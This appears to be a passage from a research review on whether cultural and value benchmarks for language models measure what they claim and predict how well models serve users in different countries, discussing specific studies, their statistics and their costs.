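National borders still made a difference among the Ewe, who live in both Ghana and Togo. Those in Ghana clustered with other Ghanaian groups, while those in Togo clustered with groups from Togo and Benin. This supports Akaliyski and colleagues' idea that belonging to the same nation makes people's values more alike. But many Afrobarometer questions are about government, and people with the same government have a reason to answer alike whatever their culture. Van Pinxteren also kept only questions that were related to published national culture scores, which may have favoured questions on which countries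 differ. The 67% could therefore be too high.

A single score for a large country can hide regional differences that resemble those between countries. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* reports that 60 Russian regions differ on a scale from individualism to collectivism much like the one that separates nations, and that this scale is related to wealth in a similar way across regions and across nations.

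### Whom do models agree with in Europe?

Most studies of models and values compare only countries, even when the surveys also record respondents' income, religion and education. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses this information from the European Social Survey, which questioned 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024.

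Researchers asked ten models 47 of the survey's questions about values and opinions in English, 20 times each, and used each model's most common answer. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Mistral Medium 3.5 counts as two of the ten because they ran it at two reasoning levels. They left out eight questions that some models would not answer.

For each person and question, they calculated an alignment score:

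score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

A person's overall score is the average over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, each step of disagreement lowers the score by about 0.09.

| Groups compared (higher score first) | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
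| Women and men | 0.010 |
| People with Western and non-Western migrant backgrounds | 0.007 |

*Averages over the ten models.*

The models were closest to people who were richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. These differences are modest, and even the largest gap between two countries, Sweden and Bulgaria, is only about one step on a scale from 0 to 10. The religious gap may come largely from a few questions about gay rights and gender equality, on which most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. Some models were closer to younger people and others to older people.

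Wightman and colleagues tested whether Swedes match the models better simply because more of them are educated, well off or secular. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, and the differences between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

They then measured how well people's country and social characteristics predicted their scores. Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). For every model, country explained about as much as all 15 social characteristics together, or more. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. Income, religion and the other characteristics had much the same effects across Europe.

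The choice of questions made a large difference. The survey includes 21 questions about broad personal values, which ask respondents how much they resemble a described person. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less on these questions, and less than the social characteristics did. Opinions on topics such as climate policy or the European Union may depend more on a country's politics and media than broad personal values do.

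These percentages describe agreement with a model, not people's values. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, people who answer 3 and 7 get the same score even though they disagree. Mistral Large tended to choose the middle of the scale, so its scores depend more on how strongly people answer than on which side they take. This may be why country explained so little for that model. The survey also samples only private households, so it misses people in prisons and care homes. Because the study covers only Europe and Israel, it cannot show whether religion or class matters as much in India or Nigeria.

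### When is a country a good enough proxy?

The main defence of national tests is practical. Governments pass laws, run schools and set public holidays, and most available data are national. A test with coarse categories may also be better than no test. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly agree. They want communities to help design tests, but they consider the nation useful as one layer among several, for example when a regulator needs national results.

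Treating each country as one culture is easiest to defend for things that a state decides, such as when children start school or which days are public holidays. It also works for finding gross errors. When GPT-4 described South Korean life in answer to questions about North Korea, the mistake was clear without a breakdown by class or region. A developer deciding where to collect more data can also start with the countries where a model does worst.

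A national score is much weaker evidence of how well a model knows a particular group. Suppose that 90% of a country's people belong to one ethnic group, and that a model correctly answers 90% of questions about their customs but only 40% of questions about everyone else's. A test that represented the population perfectly would give a score of 85%, which looks fine. In practice, the test may leave out the minority's customs entirely, because a majority vote decides which answers count.

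A coarse test can even be worse than none if people stop investigating once they have a score. Without data on Uganda, a company knows that it has to ask people there, but once it has a good score for "Uganda", it may never find out which Ugandans wrote the answer key.

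## Do test scores predict how a model serves people in practice?

A company planning to offer a chatbot in Uganda has to choose a model. Even with a fair test of Ugandan culture, it would need to know whether the model with the higher score gives Ugandans better help.

### What evidence would show that a test is useful?

Researchers could ask people in several countries to bring their own tasks, such as a letter to a landlord, a wedding speech or a question about a family quarrel. These people would rate replies from several models without knowing which model wrote each one. If a cultural test predicts how well models serve people, models with higher scores for a country should get better ratings there. Researchers would also need to count errors, because people can be pleased with a reply that gets a local law wrong.

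Stronger models tend to do better at most things, including culture tests, so the researchers would have to check whether the culture score predicts the ratings better than a general ability score does. If it doesn't, the company could skip the culture test.

As of December 2026, no known study tests whether benchmark scores predict how well a model's text serves people in several countries. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, lists two parts of such a study as future work: checking whether higher benchmark scores lead to greater user satisfaction, and comparing users across regions.

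*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. The replies differed in the values they expressed, including those on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Preferences varied widely within every country, and a substantial share of people fell into each quarter of the map. A model tuned to a country's average position would therefore give many people there replies they like less. The study shows what people prefer, but not whether a model's test score predicts how much they will like its replies.

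*TALES* (2025) had people check model-written stories for seven kinds of error, including clichés and unlikely events, and tested the models' cultural knowledge separately. *PLURAL* (2026) scores models on nine dimensions from GLOBE, another international study of culture, and used human evaluators. Its groups of evaluators were small, with 33 people in Japan and 75 in Brazil, and 57 of the Brazilians were men.

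The closest match to the missing study is *CultureScore* (2026), which tested video generators. It had five residents of each of nine countries rank three generators by how faithfully they showed the local culture, then checked whether two automatic measures gave the same ranking. Three generators can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the residents' ranking one time in six.

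### Stories and explanations for 193 nationalities

Bhatt and Diaz made an early attempt to connect value surveys with the kind of text that users ask for. In early 2024, they prompted six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, to write children's stories and explanations for each nationality. The stories covered 35 topics, such as honesty and farm animals, and the explanations covered 345, such as elections and inertia. The models answered every prompt five times, in most cases at two temperatures, producing about four million texts.

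The study used word edit distance to measure how much the texts varied. This is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. Turning "Tommy found a red apple" into "Raj found a ripe mango" takes three replacements in five words, so the distance is 0.6. The variance is half the average squared distance over all pairs of texts.

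Some of this variation is chance, because a model seldom writes the same story twice. Bhatt and Diaz therefore compared the variance across nationalities with the variance among the five replies for a single nationality. The variance across nationalities was larger for every model and both tasks. Stories varied more than explanations did, as expected, since a topic like inertia is the same everywhere. The words that distinguished nationalities were often fitting. For example, GPT-3.5 mentioned the Bundestag when explaining politics to Germans and Brexit when explaining it to Britons.

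Next they asked whether countries with similar values got similar texts. For each country, they ranked the others by how much their texts overlapped with its own, and again by how close their survey values were to its own. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. If the country is Denmark and the others are Sweden, Japan and Nigeria, there are three pairs to compare. If the rankings agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on the third, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

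Bhatt and Diaz ran this comparison with Hofstede's six dimensions for 94 countries and with 249 World Values Survey questions for 64 countries. The average correlations were close to zero for both. They were slightly positive in nearly every case for Hofstede's dimensions and mostly slightly negative for the World Values Survey. Even these small correlations were statistically significant because there were so many texts.

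They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of cultural competence do not correlate, and that a model could reflect every country's survey values perfectly and still lack cultural competence in real tasks. The second claim is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support. It compares the models' texts with the survey answers of human populations and uses no test scores from the models themselves. To test the claim, the researchers would have had to give the six models a value questionnaire or a knowledge test and check whether the models with better scores wrote better texts.

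Even a model that adapts its answers well to each audience could have a correlation near zero. Danes and Swedes have similar values, but an explanation of elections should mention the Folketing for Danes and the Riksdag for Swedes. An explanation of photosynthesis can be the same for everyone, however much their values differ.

Another problem is that the overlap measure counts shared words, including names. Tommy, Jack and Lily were among the most distinctive words in GPT-3.5's stories for both Americans and Britons. The texts for two countries can therefore be similar because parents there choose similar names, even if the countries' values differ.

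It is also unknown whether adapting a text to the reader's nationality helps, because nobody from the 193 countries judged the texts or checked whether the explanations were correct. Bhatt and Diaz acknowledge this and cite earlier research in which people had mixed reactions to an email system that adapted its suggested replies to their identity.

### Do models choose in line with the values they state?

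A value probe would be a better guide to practice if a model's stated values predicted its choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics (such as health and religion) and 56 values (such as loyalty and social power) from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For each of the 7,392 combinations, the researchers first asked each model whether it agreed with the value. In a separate task, they asked it to choose between two described actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. They averaged the answers over eight phrasings of each task.

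The choice contradicted the stated value in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, makes the gap look much larger because it ignores cases in which the model accepted the value both times, which were the large majority. The score here equals 2a / (2a + b), where a is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times and b is the number of contradictions. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect.

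The raw percentages overstate the models' consistency, though, because models agreed with most values and usually chose the actions that expressed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself in 19% of cases. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it would have done so in about 21% if it had ignored its stated values and always picked the action that expressed the value. GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices matched in about 85% of cases, while unrelated answers with the same overall proportions would match in about 71%. Stated values therefore helped somewhat in predicting GPT-4o-mini's choices, but almost not at all in predicting GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

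Some contradictions may also come from the test items. In a scenario about work in India, one model disagreed with "social power" but chose an action in which a person makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. A manager with no interest in power could do the same things.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used more realistic situations. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible responses, each expressing one of ten broad values from Schwartz's theory. This produced 15,000 four-option questions. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered them and filled in Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. Forty-seven people in the United States also filled in the questionnaire and answered about 110 of the questions each.

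For each value, the researchers compared its questionnaire score with how often the model or person chose the matching option. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values, chance could easily produce correlations of this size. Four of the models picked the right option 88.7% of the time when told which value to look for, so misunderstanding the options doesn't explain the weak correlation.

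The human figure shows that the link between questionnaire answers and choices is weak in people too. Social scientists still find value questionnaires useful for people, but they can check the answers against what people do over years. Nobody has comparable evidence for models.

The scenarios may also measure good sense more than values. In one, a separated mother objects that her son's father is taking the boy to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans, proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle. Many advisers would propose the meeting whatever they value most. This could explain why how often models chose each value correlated at 0.99 or higher between every pair of models, and why the models' average choices correlated at 0.99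 with the average person's.

That uniformity matters more than the 0.32 to anyone who compares models with a questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro's questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.70 with the other models' scores, while all the remaining pairs were above 0.85. Yet the advice it favoured in the scenarios was almost the same as theirs.

Both experiments had models pick from written options, so the "actions" were still answers to a test. Such tasks can also be as sensitive to set-up as a questionnaire. In the cover-letter experiment, asking for reasons changed some of the models' preferences.

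### Is personal advice too individualist?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, studied free-form advice from language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash replied to ten dilemmas, such as a wife whose husband expects her to give up her career, or an eldest child offered a job abroad while their parents need support. The prompts covered ten countries and were written in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The study then subtracted from these scores a figure for each country based on a related World Values Survey question.

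On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. The replies were more collectivist than the survey figures only for Japan, by 0.43 points.

The sizes of these gaps are doubtful. The study reports rescaling each survey question so that the lowest possible answer became 1 and the highest became 5. But in its table, China scores 1.00 and Mexico 5.00 on authority, and Japan scores 5.00 on both divorce and religion. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. More probably, the rescaling stretched the range of national averages, which would exaggerate the differences between countries. It would also make Japan's result almost inevitable on some dilemmas, since no reply can score above 5.

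The scores for the replies don't depend on the rescaling. When English prompts named the country, the average was 4.40 for Germany, 3.78 for Nigeria, 3.50 for Japan and 3.05 for India. The advice leaned towards individualism nearly everywhere, which is consistent with the preference for self-expression that value probes find. This is some evidence that the questionnaires' broad result extends to advice. It is weaker than it looks, because the scoring models knew which country each person came from and may have rated the same words as more collectivist when they were meant for someone from India. The two models' ratings correlated at only 0.58, and no people checked them.

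Even an accurately measured gap between the advice and a country's values would not show that the advice was bad. In one dilemma, a person has had severe anxiety for almost a year. A doctor recommends therapy, the family objects, and the person writes, "I genuinely need help." The study counts a reply that encourages therapy as individualist and compares it with how important religion is in the person's country. By that standard, advice to see a therapist is badly out of line with Nigerian values, even though a Nigerian doctor gives that advice in the dilemma. Several other dilemmas also state what the person wants, and a useful reply has to consider that along with the family's wishes.

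### Can a model use what it knows?

Knowledge tests use direct questions about customs, but users often don't know that a custom matters. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a request conflicts with a custom when nobody asks about it. Its Cultural Benchmark covers ten countries and 20 sensitive points in each, such as the association of chrysanthemums with death in France. Another is that many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. In the short version of the bread item, the user just mentions a plan that breaks the custom. In the long versions, the plan is a minor detail in a larger request. NormAd also places customs in everyday scenes, but there the model's task is to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable.

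Two native speakers from each country, who had lived there for at least 15 years, helped select the 200 short prompts and 1,000 long ones. GPT-5.2 then rated whether each reply showed awareness of the problem. Its ratings matched those of human judges on about 88% of a sample.

| Model | Noticed in a short prompt | Noticed inside a larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
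| GPT-5 mini | 82.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| Average of all ten models | 83.2% | 49.9% |

*Six of the ten leading models that Choi and colleagues tested. Newer models have since replaced several of them.*

Every model did worse on the long prompts. GPT-5.4 and Grok scored almost the same on the short prompts, but GPT-5.4 identified the problem within a larger task more than twice as often as Grok. A company that tested them only on the short prompts would have seen no reason to prefer either.

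Scores on the short prompts still correlated with scores on the long ones, at about 0.87 across the ten models. Without Llama and Mistral, the two weakest models, the correlation falls to about 0.71. Models that did badly on the short prompts also did badly on the long ones, but some that did well on the short prompts did badly on the long ones too. This fits the view that a model must both know a custom and recognise when it applies in order to respect it.

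The researchers chose sensitive points that models might overlook and made the surrounding requests distracting on purpose, so the 49.9% figure doesn't mean that models miss half of such problems in ordinary use. The long prompts also differ in length and framing, so hiding the detail may not account for the whole drop. The score measures only whether a reply recognised the problem, not whether a user would have found the warning helpful or tiresome in the middle of a request for something else.

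### Which country does a model assume?

When a user names no country, a model may have to assume one. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about customs, food, politics and other topics and translated them into 23 more languages, for a total of 31,680. One question is about what values shape family life "in region/place". They instructed the models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. They gave the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, and used another model to record which countries the answers mentioned.

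The models mostly chose countries where the language of the prompt is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. When these countries were excluded, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preference for Japan was strongest in English, where the models mentioned it 2,893 times in reply to 10,560 prompts. It was much weaker in languages with little online text, such as Assamese, where they mentioned Japan only 41 times.

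Value surveys place most models near northern Europe and the English-speaking countries, so this preference for Japan would be hard to guess from them. A model's choice of examples is different from its values, and it may choose Japan because many people have written about Japanese customs for foreigners. The researchers found the first clear signs of the preference after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example replies, so the choice of those replies may matter too.

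Few users tell a chatbot to choose a country, so the experiment shows a tendency that could affect ordinary replies but doesn't measure how often it does. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, covers matters where a wrong assumption would do more harm. Its 2,156 questions in 12 languages concern laws, dates and measurements that differ from place to place, but don't name the place. If a model assumes the wrong country, even an accurate account of that country's law is of no use to someone who needs to know their own.

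### Not shown to predict, or shown not to predict?

Defenders of cultural tests can fairly argue that a test can be useful even if its scores are only weakly related to performance on one task. A driving theory exam may not predict how well someone parks, but an examiner still wants to know whether they recognise a stop sign. A knowledge test can show that a model confuses North Korea with South Korea, even if its score doesn't predict how users rate the model's stories.

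A test may still predict good service even if researchers have not shown that it does. To show that it does not, they would need a sound measure of service and enough models to detect any link. With six models, the number that Bhatt and Diaz used, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between test scores and user ratings were 0.5, a study of six models would miss it about five times in six, while a study of 30 would detect it about four times in five.

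Unreliable measures also make a link look weaker than it is. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a value probe and a set of user ratings each had a reliability of 0.5, a perfect correlation between the things they measure would appear as 0.5.

By this standard, nobody has shown that cultural tests fail to predict how well models serve people. The near-zero correlations from Bhatt and Diaz involve neither test scores nor ratings. The studies of stated values and choices come closer because they measured both in the same models. Their results count against using a questionnaire to predict particular decisions, but provide little evidence about whether users in different countries would be satisfied.

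The evidence is better for knowledge tests than for value probes. In the results from Choi and colleagues, models that recognised a custom when it was the whole subject of a prompt were generally better at noticing it in a larger task. This result links two tests and does not measure outcomes for users, but the second test resembles something users do.

The missing evidence matters more for some uses of a score than for others. A developer who uses a knowledge test only to find mistakes doesn't need the total score to predict anything. But a company that cites a score to advertise a model as suitable for Turkish customers is making a claim about those customers, and should first ask some of them whether the model suits them.

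## What would a better test look like, and what would it cost?

Researchers who want better evidence can give models the existing questionnaires more carefully, or replace them with tasks closer to what users ask for. Repeating the questionnaires carefully costs a few dollars per model, while a new test based on the answers of several hundred people costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### Repairing the surveys

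Most of the known faults in value probes have remedies, which fit into a short protocol:

1. Publish the plan before collecting any answers, a practice known as preregistration. State the claim, the populations, the prompts, the distance measures and the result that would count against the claim.
2. Ask each item in at least 30 phrasings, with the answer options in both orders.
3. Repeat every version at the temperature that ordinary users get, and keep all the replies.
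4. Use the survey's own options in half of the prompts, and add a neutral option such as "no preference" in the other half.
5. Report refusals and unclear replies for each item, and never fill the gaps with a middle answer.
6. Report one distance measure that compares averages and one that compares whole distributions.
7. With Hofstede's questionnaire, report only comparisons in which the unknown constant cancels out.
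8. Run the same calculations on a program that answers at random and on one that always gives the average country's answers.

Step 4 needs both versions. The people surveyed chose from the original options, so only the model's replies to those options can be compared with theirs. The neutral option shows whether the model states a preference when it doesn't have to.

With ten items, 30 phrasings and 20 samples, one model answers 10 × 30 × 20 = 6,000 queries. Testing both orders and both sets of options adds no queries if each of the four combinations gets five of the 20 samples. A short question and its answer take perhaps 150 tokens, so the whole run uses about 900,000 tokens and costs $9 at an assumed price of $10 per million. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost rises to about $70. Testing in other languages costs more, mainly because native speakers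 have to check the translations.

The number of phrasings matters more than the number of samples. With P phrasings and S samples of each, the uncertainty in a model's average answer (its standard error) is roughly:

√(σ_prompt² / P + σ_seed² / (P × S))

In Nguyen and Ahmad's figures, GPT-4o-mini's answers about national pride vary by 0.51 points across prompts and 0.32 by chance. With that much variation, asking one phrasing 600 times leaves an uncertainty of 0.51 points. Asking 30 phrasings once each reduces it to 0.11, and asking each one 20 times reduces it only slightly further, to 0.09. The extra samples still help show how widely the replies vary.

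Preregistration takes time but no money, and it prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. A team that could use any of four distance measures, three temperatures and two ways of treating refusals would have 24 possible analyses. If each had a 5% chance of a false finding, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 71%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

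This protocol makes value probes more reliable, but it cannot make them valid for every purpose.

### Which tasks count as cultural?

Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, want researchers to count any task as cultural if success depends on cultural context, knowledge, norms or users' expectations, instead of treating culture as a separate subject with its own tests. Writing an email is one such task. Koreans often begin a work email to a superior with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather, and a test based on English emails would not check for this. Similarly, a chatbot that says "Good question!" in Korean may use correct grammar but sound awkward because it follows English habits of conversation.

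General exams can depend on culture too. Oh and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, require culturally sensitive knowledge. Accounting for this can change how models rank. A question about one country's history is a fair test of knowledge about that country, but it becomes a problem when a developer translates the exam and treats the score as a measure of general ability in the new language.

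The definition excludes few tasks, so it doesn't tell a developer what to test first. It is more useful as a reason to ask who chose a task and whether people elsewhere would judge a reply the same way. For example, Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If Japanese users rate a chatbot 3.4 out of 5 and Americans rate it 4.1, it may be serving both groups equally well. Comparing Japanese users' ratings of two chatbots avoids most of this problem.

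### Building a test from real situations

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset from October 2026 that replaces abstract questions with specific situations. The data tables list 924 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who answered about 4,200 different questions. One question is whether a person should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight.

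The researchers collected candidate questions from logs of real chatbot conversations, social media, public documents and earlier datasets. Models wrote some of the questions. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers used GPT-5.2 and other models to filter the rest.

| Filter | What a question needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Value judgement | Values, rather than facts or fixed rules, determine the answer |
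| Realism | A web search suggests that people in the country face or discuss the situation |
| Value diversity | Models answering from several cultural perspectives give at least two defensible rankings of values, with different decisions or different strategies and reasons |
| Cultural distinctiveness | Answers that models write for the target country differ enough from those they write for other countries |
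| Link to theory | Changing the priority of a value from an established scheme, such as Hofstede's, could change the decision |

To measure distinctiveness, a judge model compared the target country's answer with each of the others. It scored each pair 0, 1 or 2 for how much the answers differed in values, stance and justification, with a separate score for each. A question passed if the median values score was at least 1 and the median scores for stance and justification added up to at least 1.5.

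Participants then chose from the remaining questions, but could answer only those they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance, distinctiveness and realism in their own culture. They selected relevant values from a short list, ranked them, wrote an answer and described inappropriate responses. They did this once for what their community expects and once for their own view.

Such questions have no answer key, so the researchers compare the values that the answers express. In one of their methods, each value gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly an answer expresses it, and dividing that score by the answer's total gives the value's share. An answer that expresses conformity strongly (2) and security weakly (1) is 67% conformity and 33% security. The researchers average these shares over people and compare them with a model's. Suppose a community's shares are 50% conformity, 30% security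 and 20% self-direction, and a model's are 30%, 30% and 40%. One measure of the gap, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (20 + 0 + 20) / 2 = 20 percentage points.

When models simulated members of these communities, their answers varied less than those of the real participants. The models' answers were usually closer to those of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. They were also closer to what participants said their community expected than to participants' own views, which suggests that models reproduce a society's public image better than its members' opinions.

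But the two perspectives may differ partly because of the project's rules. Reviewers sent work back if more than 80% of a participant's personal answers closely resembled their answers for the community, so someone who really agreed with their community on nearly everything would have had to revise their answers.

The filters have a similar effect on differences between countries. Suppose two countries differ by 20 points on a quarter of all realistic questions and not at all on the rest. The average difference is 5 points, but a test that keeps only the distinctive questions would show 20. The filters also used the models' role-played answers to identify distinctive questions, so they could miss a real difference that those answers didn't reflect. Re3Culture is therefore better for studying how people reason about contested situations than for estimating how much countries differ.

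Participants also completed a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. Their answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak support for questionnaires, but much of the ranking may depend on the situation. On average, participants put conformity above self-direction in questions about law and justice, and far below it in questions about personal life choices. A questionnaire might still predict which of two people will give more weight to conformity in the same situation.

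Yao and colleagues also found that people's preferences between chatbot replies are a poor guide to their values. In an earlier dataset, people had explained why they preferred one reply to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. These preferences can still show whether users found the replies helpful.

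### Inferring values from debate statements

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper alternative to questionnaires. They collected 1,534 debates from Kialo, a website where people argue for and against statements such as "Organ donation should be mandatory". After dropping debates with fewer than three votes, they used GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to select the statements relevant to Hofstede's dimensions, which left 281.

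The same four models then rated, from −2 to +2, what agreeing with each statement would indicate. For example, agreeing with compulsory organ donation scores −2 for individualism, and disagreeing scores +2. Finally, the researchers asked each model to consider both sides and say whether it agreed, then averaged its scores on each dimension. The project took about 100,000 model requests.

The statements come from real arguments, and the prompts don't tell the model to answer as someone of a particular nationality. But agreement with a statement can have many causes. The researchers interpret a model's opposition to banning unpaid internships as acceptance of hierarchy, although someone might oppose a ban because they want to leave the choice to students.

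Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. Their main comparison between American and Chinese models uses only the statements on which the two groups responded differently. Because disagreement gets the opposite score to agreement, this selection gives the two groups nearly opposite scores. The direction of the difference can still be informative, but its size is not.

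The scores for all the statements give a different picture.

| Dimension | Difference between the American and Chinese averages | Difference between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 | Difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Individualism | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Masculinity | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
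| Indulgence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

*Calculated from the scores that Negru and colleagues give, on a scale from −2 to 2. The American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese.*

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, two models from the same country differed by more than the national averages did. The small national differences in power distance, individualism and indulgence are in the same direction as those in the published scores for people. But with only two models per country, this is very weak evidence that a model's values depend on where it comes from.

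### Who decides what goes into a test?

Oh and colleagues want the people affected by a model to help define the tasks and the standards for a good reply, rather than only label examples. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that social scientists help lead every stage, from defining the problem to interpreting the results. They also want communities to say which disagreements matter, and datasets to preserve annotators' reasons instead of a single majority answer. They cite SEACrowd, a project with more than 400 contributors from Southeast Asia, as evidence that large collaborations are possible.

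Local people's control over a test varies. Branco and colleagues hired nine students aged 19 to 25 to write questions for their Portuguese test. The students chose the subjects, but the researchers required short, factual questions with one right answer, and a separate team checked them. After a trial round with the students, the researchers clarified some of the rules. The students had real influence, but nine people from one generation can hardly represent the whole country.

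Re3Culture involved far more people but gave them less control over the wording. Participants chose topics and could reject questions, but the questions came from a pool that the researchers and models had filtered. The values they ranked came mostly from a list of 396 that the researchers had compiled from models' answers, although participants could add their own.

Yao and colleagues found too few suitable people in these countries on Prolific, so they hired local companies. The companies charged about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea, and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and quality checks. Participants had to complete at least 12 situations or work for three hours. If all 924 worked for three hours, the total would be about $65,000, or roughly $10 per completed situation, which would pay for about 7,000 runs of the $9 survey. This excludes the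 researchers' time and the fees for using models.

Local tests are also hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% on the Portuguese test when the prompt didn't mention Portugal. If it got 50% on a test written by Greek students, it might know more about Greece, or the Greek questions might be easier. To make scores easier to compare, researchers could give each test to a sample of local people and compare the model's score with theirs. They could also add the same few questions to every test, although those questions might suit some countries better than others.

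### Can models judge the answers?

Open answers take people a long time to score, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Oh and colleagues warn that the judge also has a cultural outlook, which may be the one the test is supposed to detect. In the study by Negru and colleagues, the four models under test even helped decide what the statements meant. If all four misread a statement the same way, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

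Yao and colleagues checked their value-judgement filter against people's labels for 100 questions. GPT-5.2's decisions matched the labels in 81 cases. It kept 50 questions, including seven it should have discarded, and discarded 12 of the 55 it should have kept.

A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether it is equally accurate for every country. Suppose 60% of answers from each of two countries express respect for elders. If the judge recognises it in 90% of those answers from one country but only 70% from the other, and makes no other errors, it will report 54% and 42%, a 12-point difference that comes entirely from the judge. Researchers can check for this problem by having local people score a random sample of answers from each country, and by repeating the analysis with a judge from another developer.

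A model acting as judge may also accept almost any answer. In Re3Culture, a model rated 95.3% of the written answers as consistent with the values that participants had ranked. Reviewers had already sent back answers that didn't follow the ranking, so a high figure was likely. But when the researchers swapped the top two values, the model still rated 84.5% as consistent. Many answers may fit either order, in which case the judge's approval is little evidence of which value a participant ranked first.

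Human judges disagree as well. Negru and colleagues had four people score a sample of the debate statements on a scale from −2 to 2. On power distance, individualism and masculinity, two people's scores for the same statement differed by about 1.2 points on average. Averaging more people's scores gives a steadier result, but it can hide real disagreement about what a statement means.

### What surveys still do better

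The World Values Survey has a human reference sample that none of the new methods can match. Yao and colleagues wanted participants of different ages, sexes, regions and ethnic groups, but they do not claim that their sample matches national populations. They also excluded people with no familiarity with language models. Re3Culture covers only four countries, compared with 92 countries and regions in the combined survey file.

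Survey questions are also easier to repeat. Researchers can ask each new model the same questions for a few dollars and reuse the human answers until a new survey wave replaces them. When a model answers by choosing a number, nobody has to interpret the reply, so researchers can compare models from different years on the same scale. Tests with open answers are also cheap to rerun if a model does the scoring, but developers replace scoring models too, and a new one may score the same answers differently.
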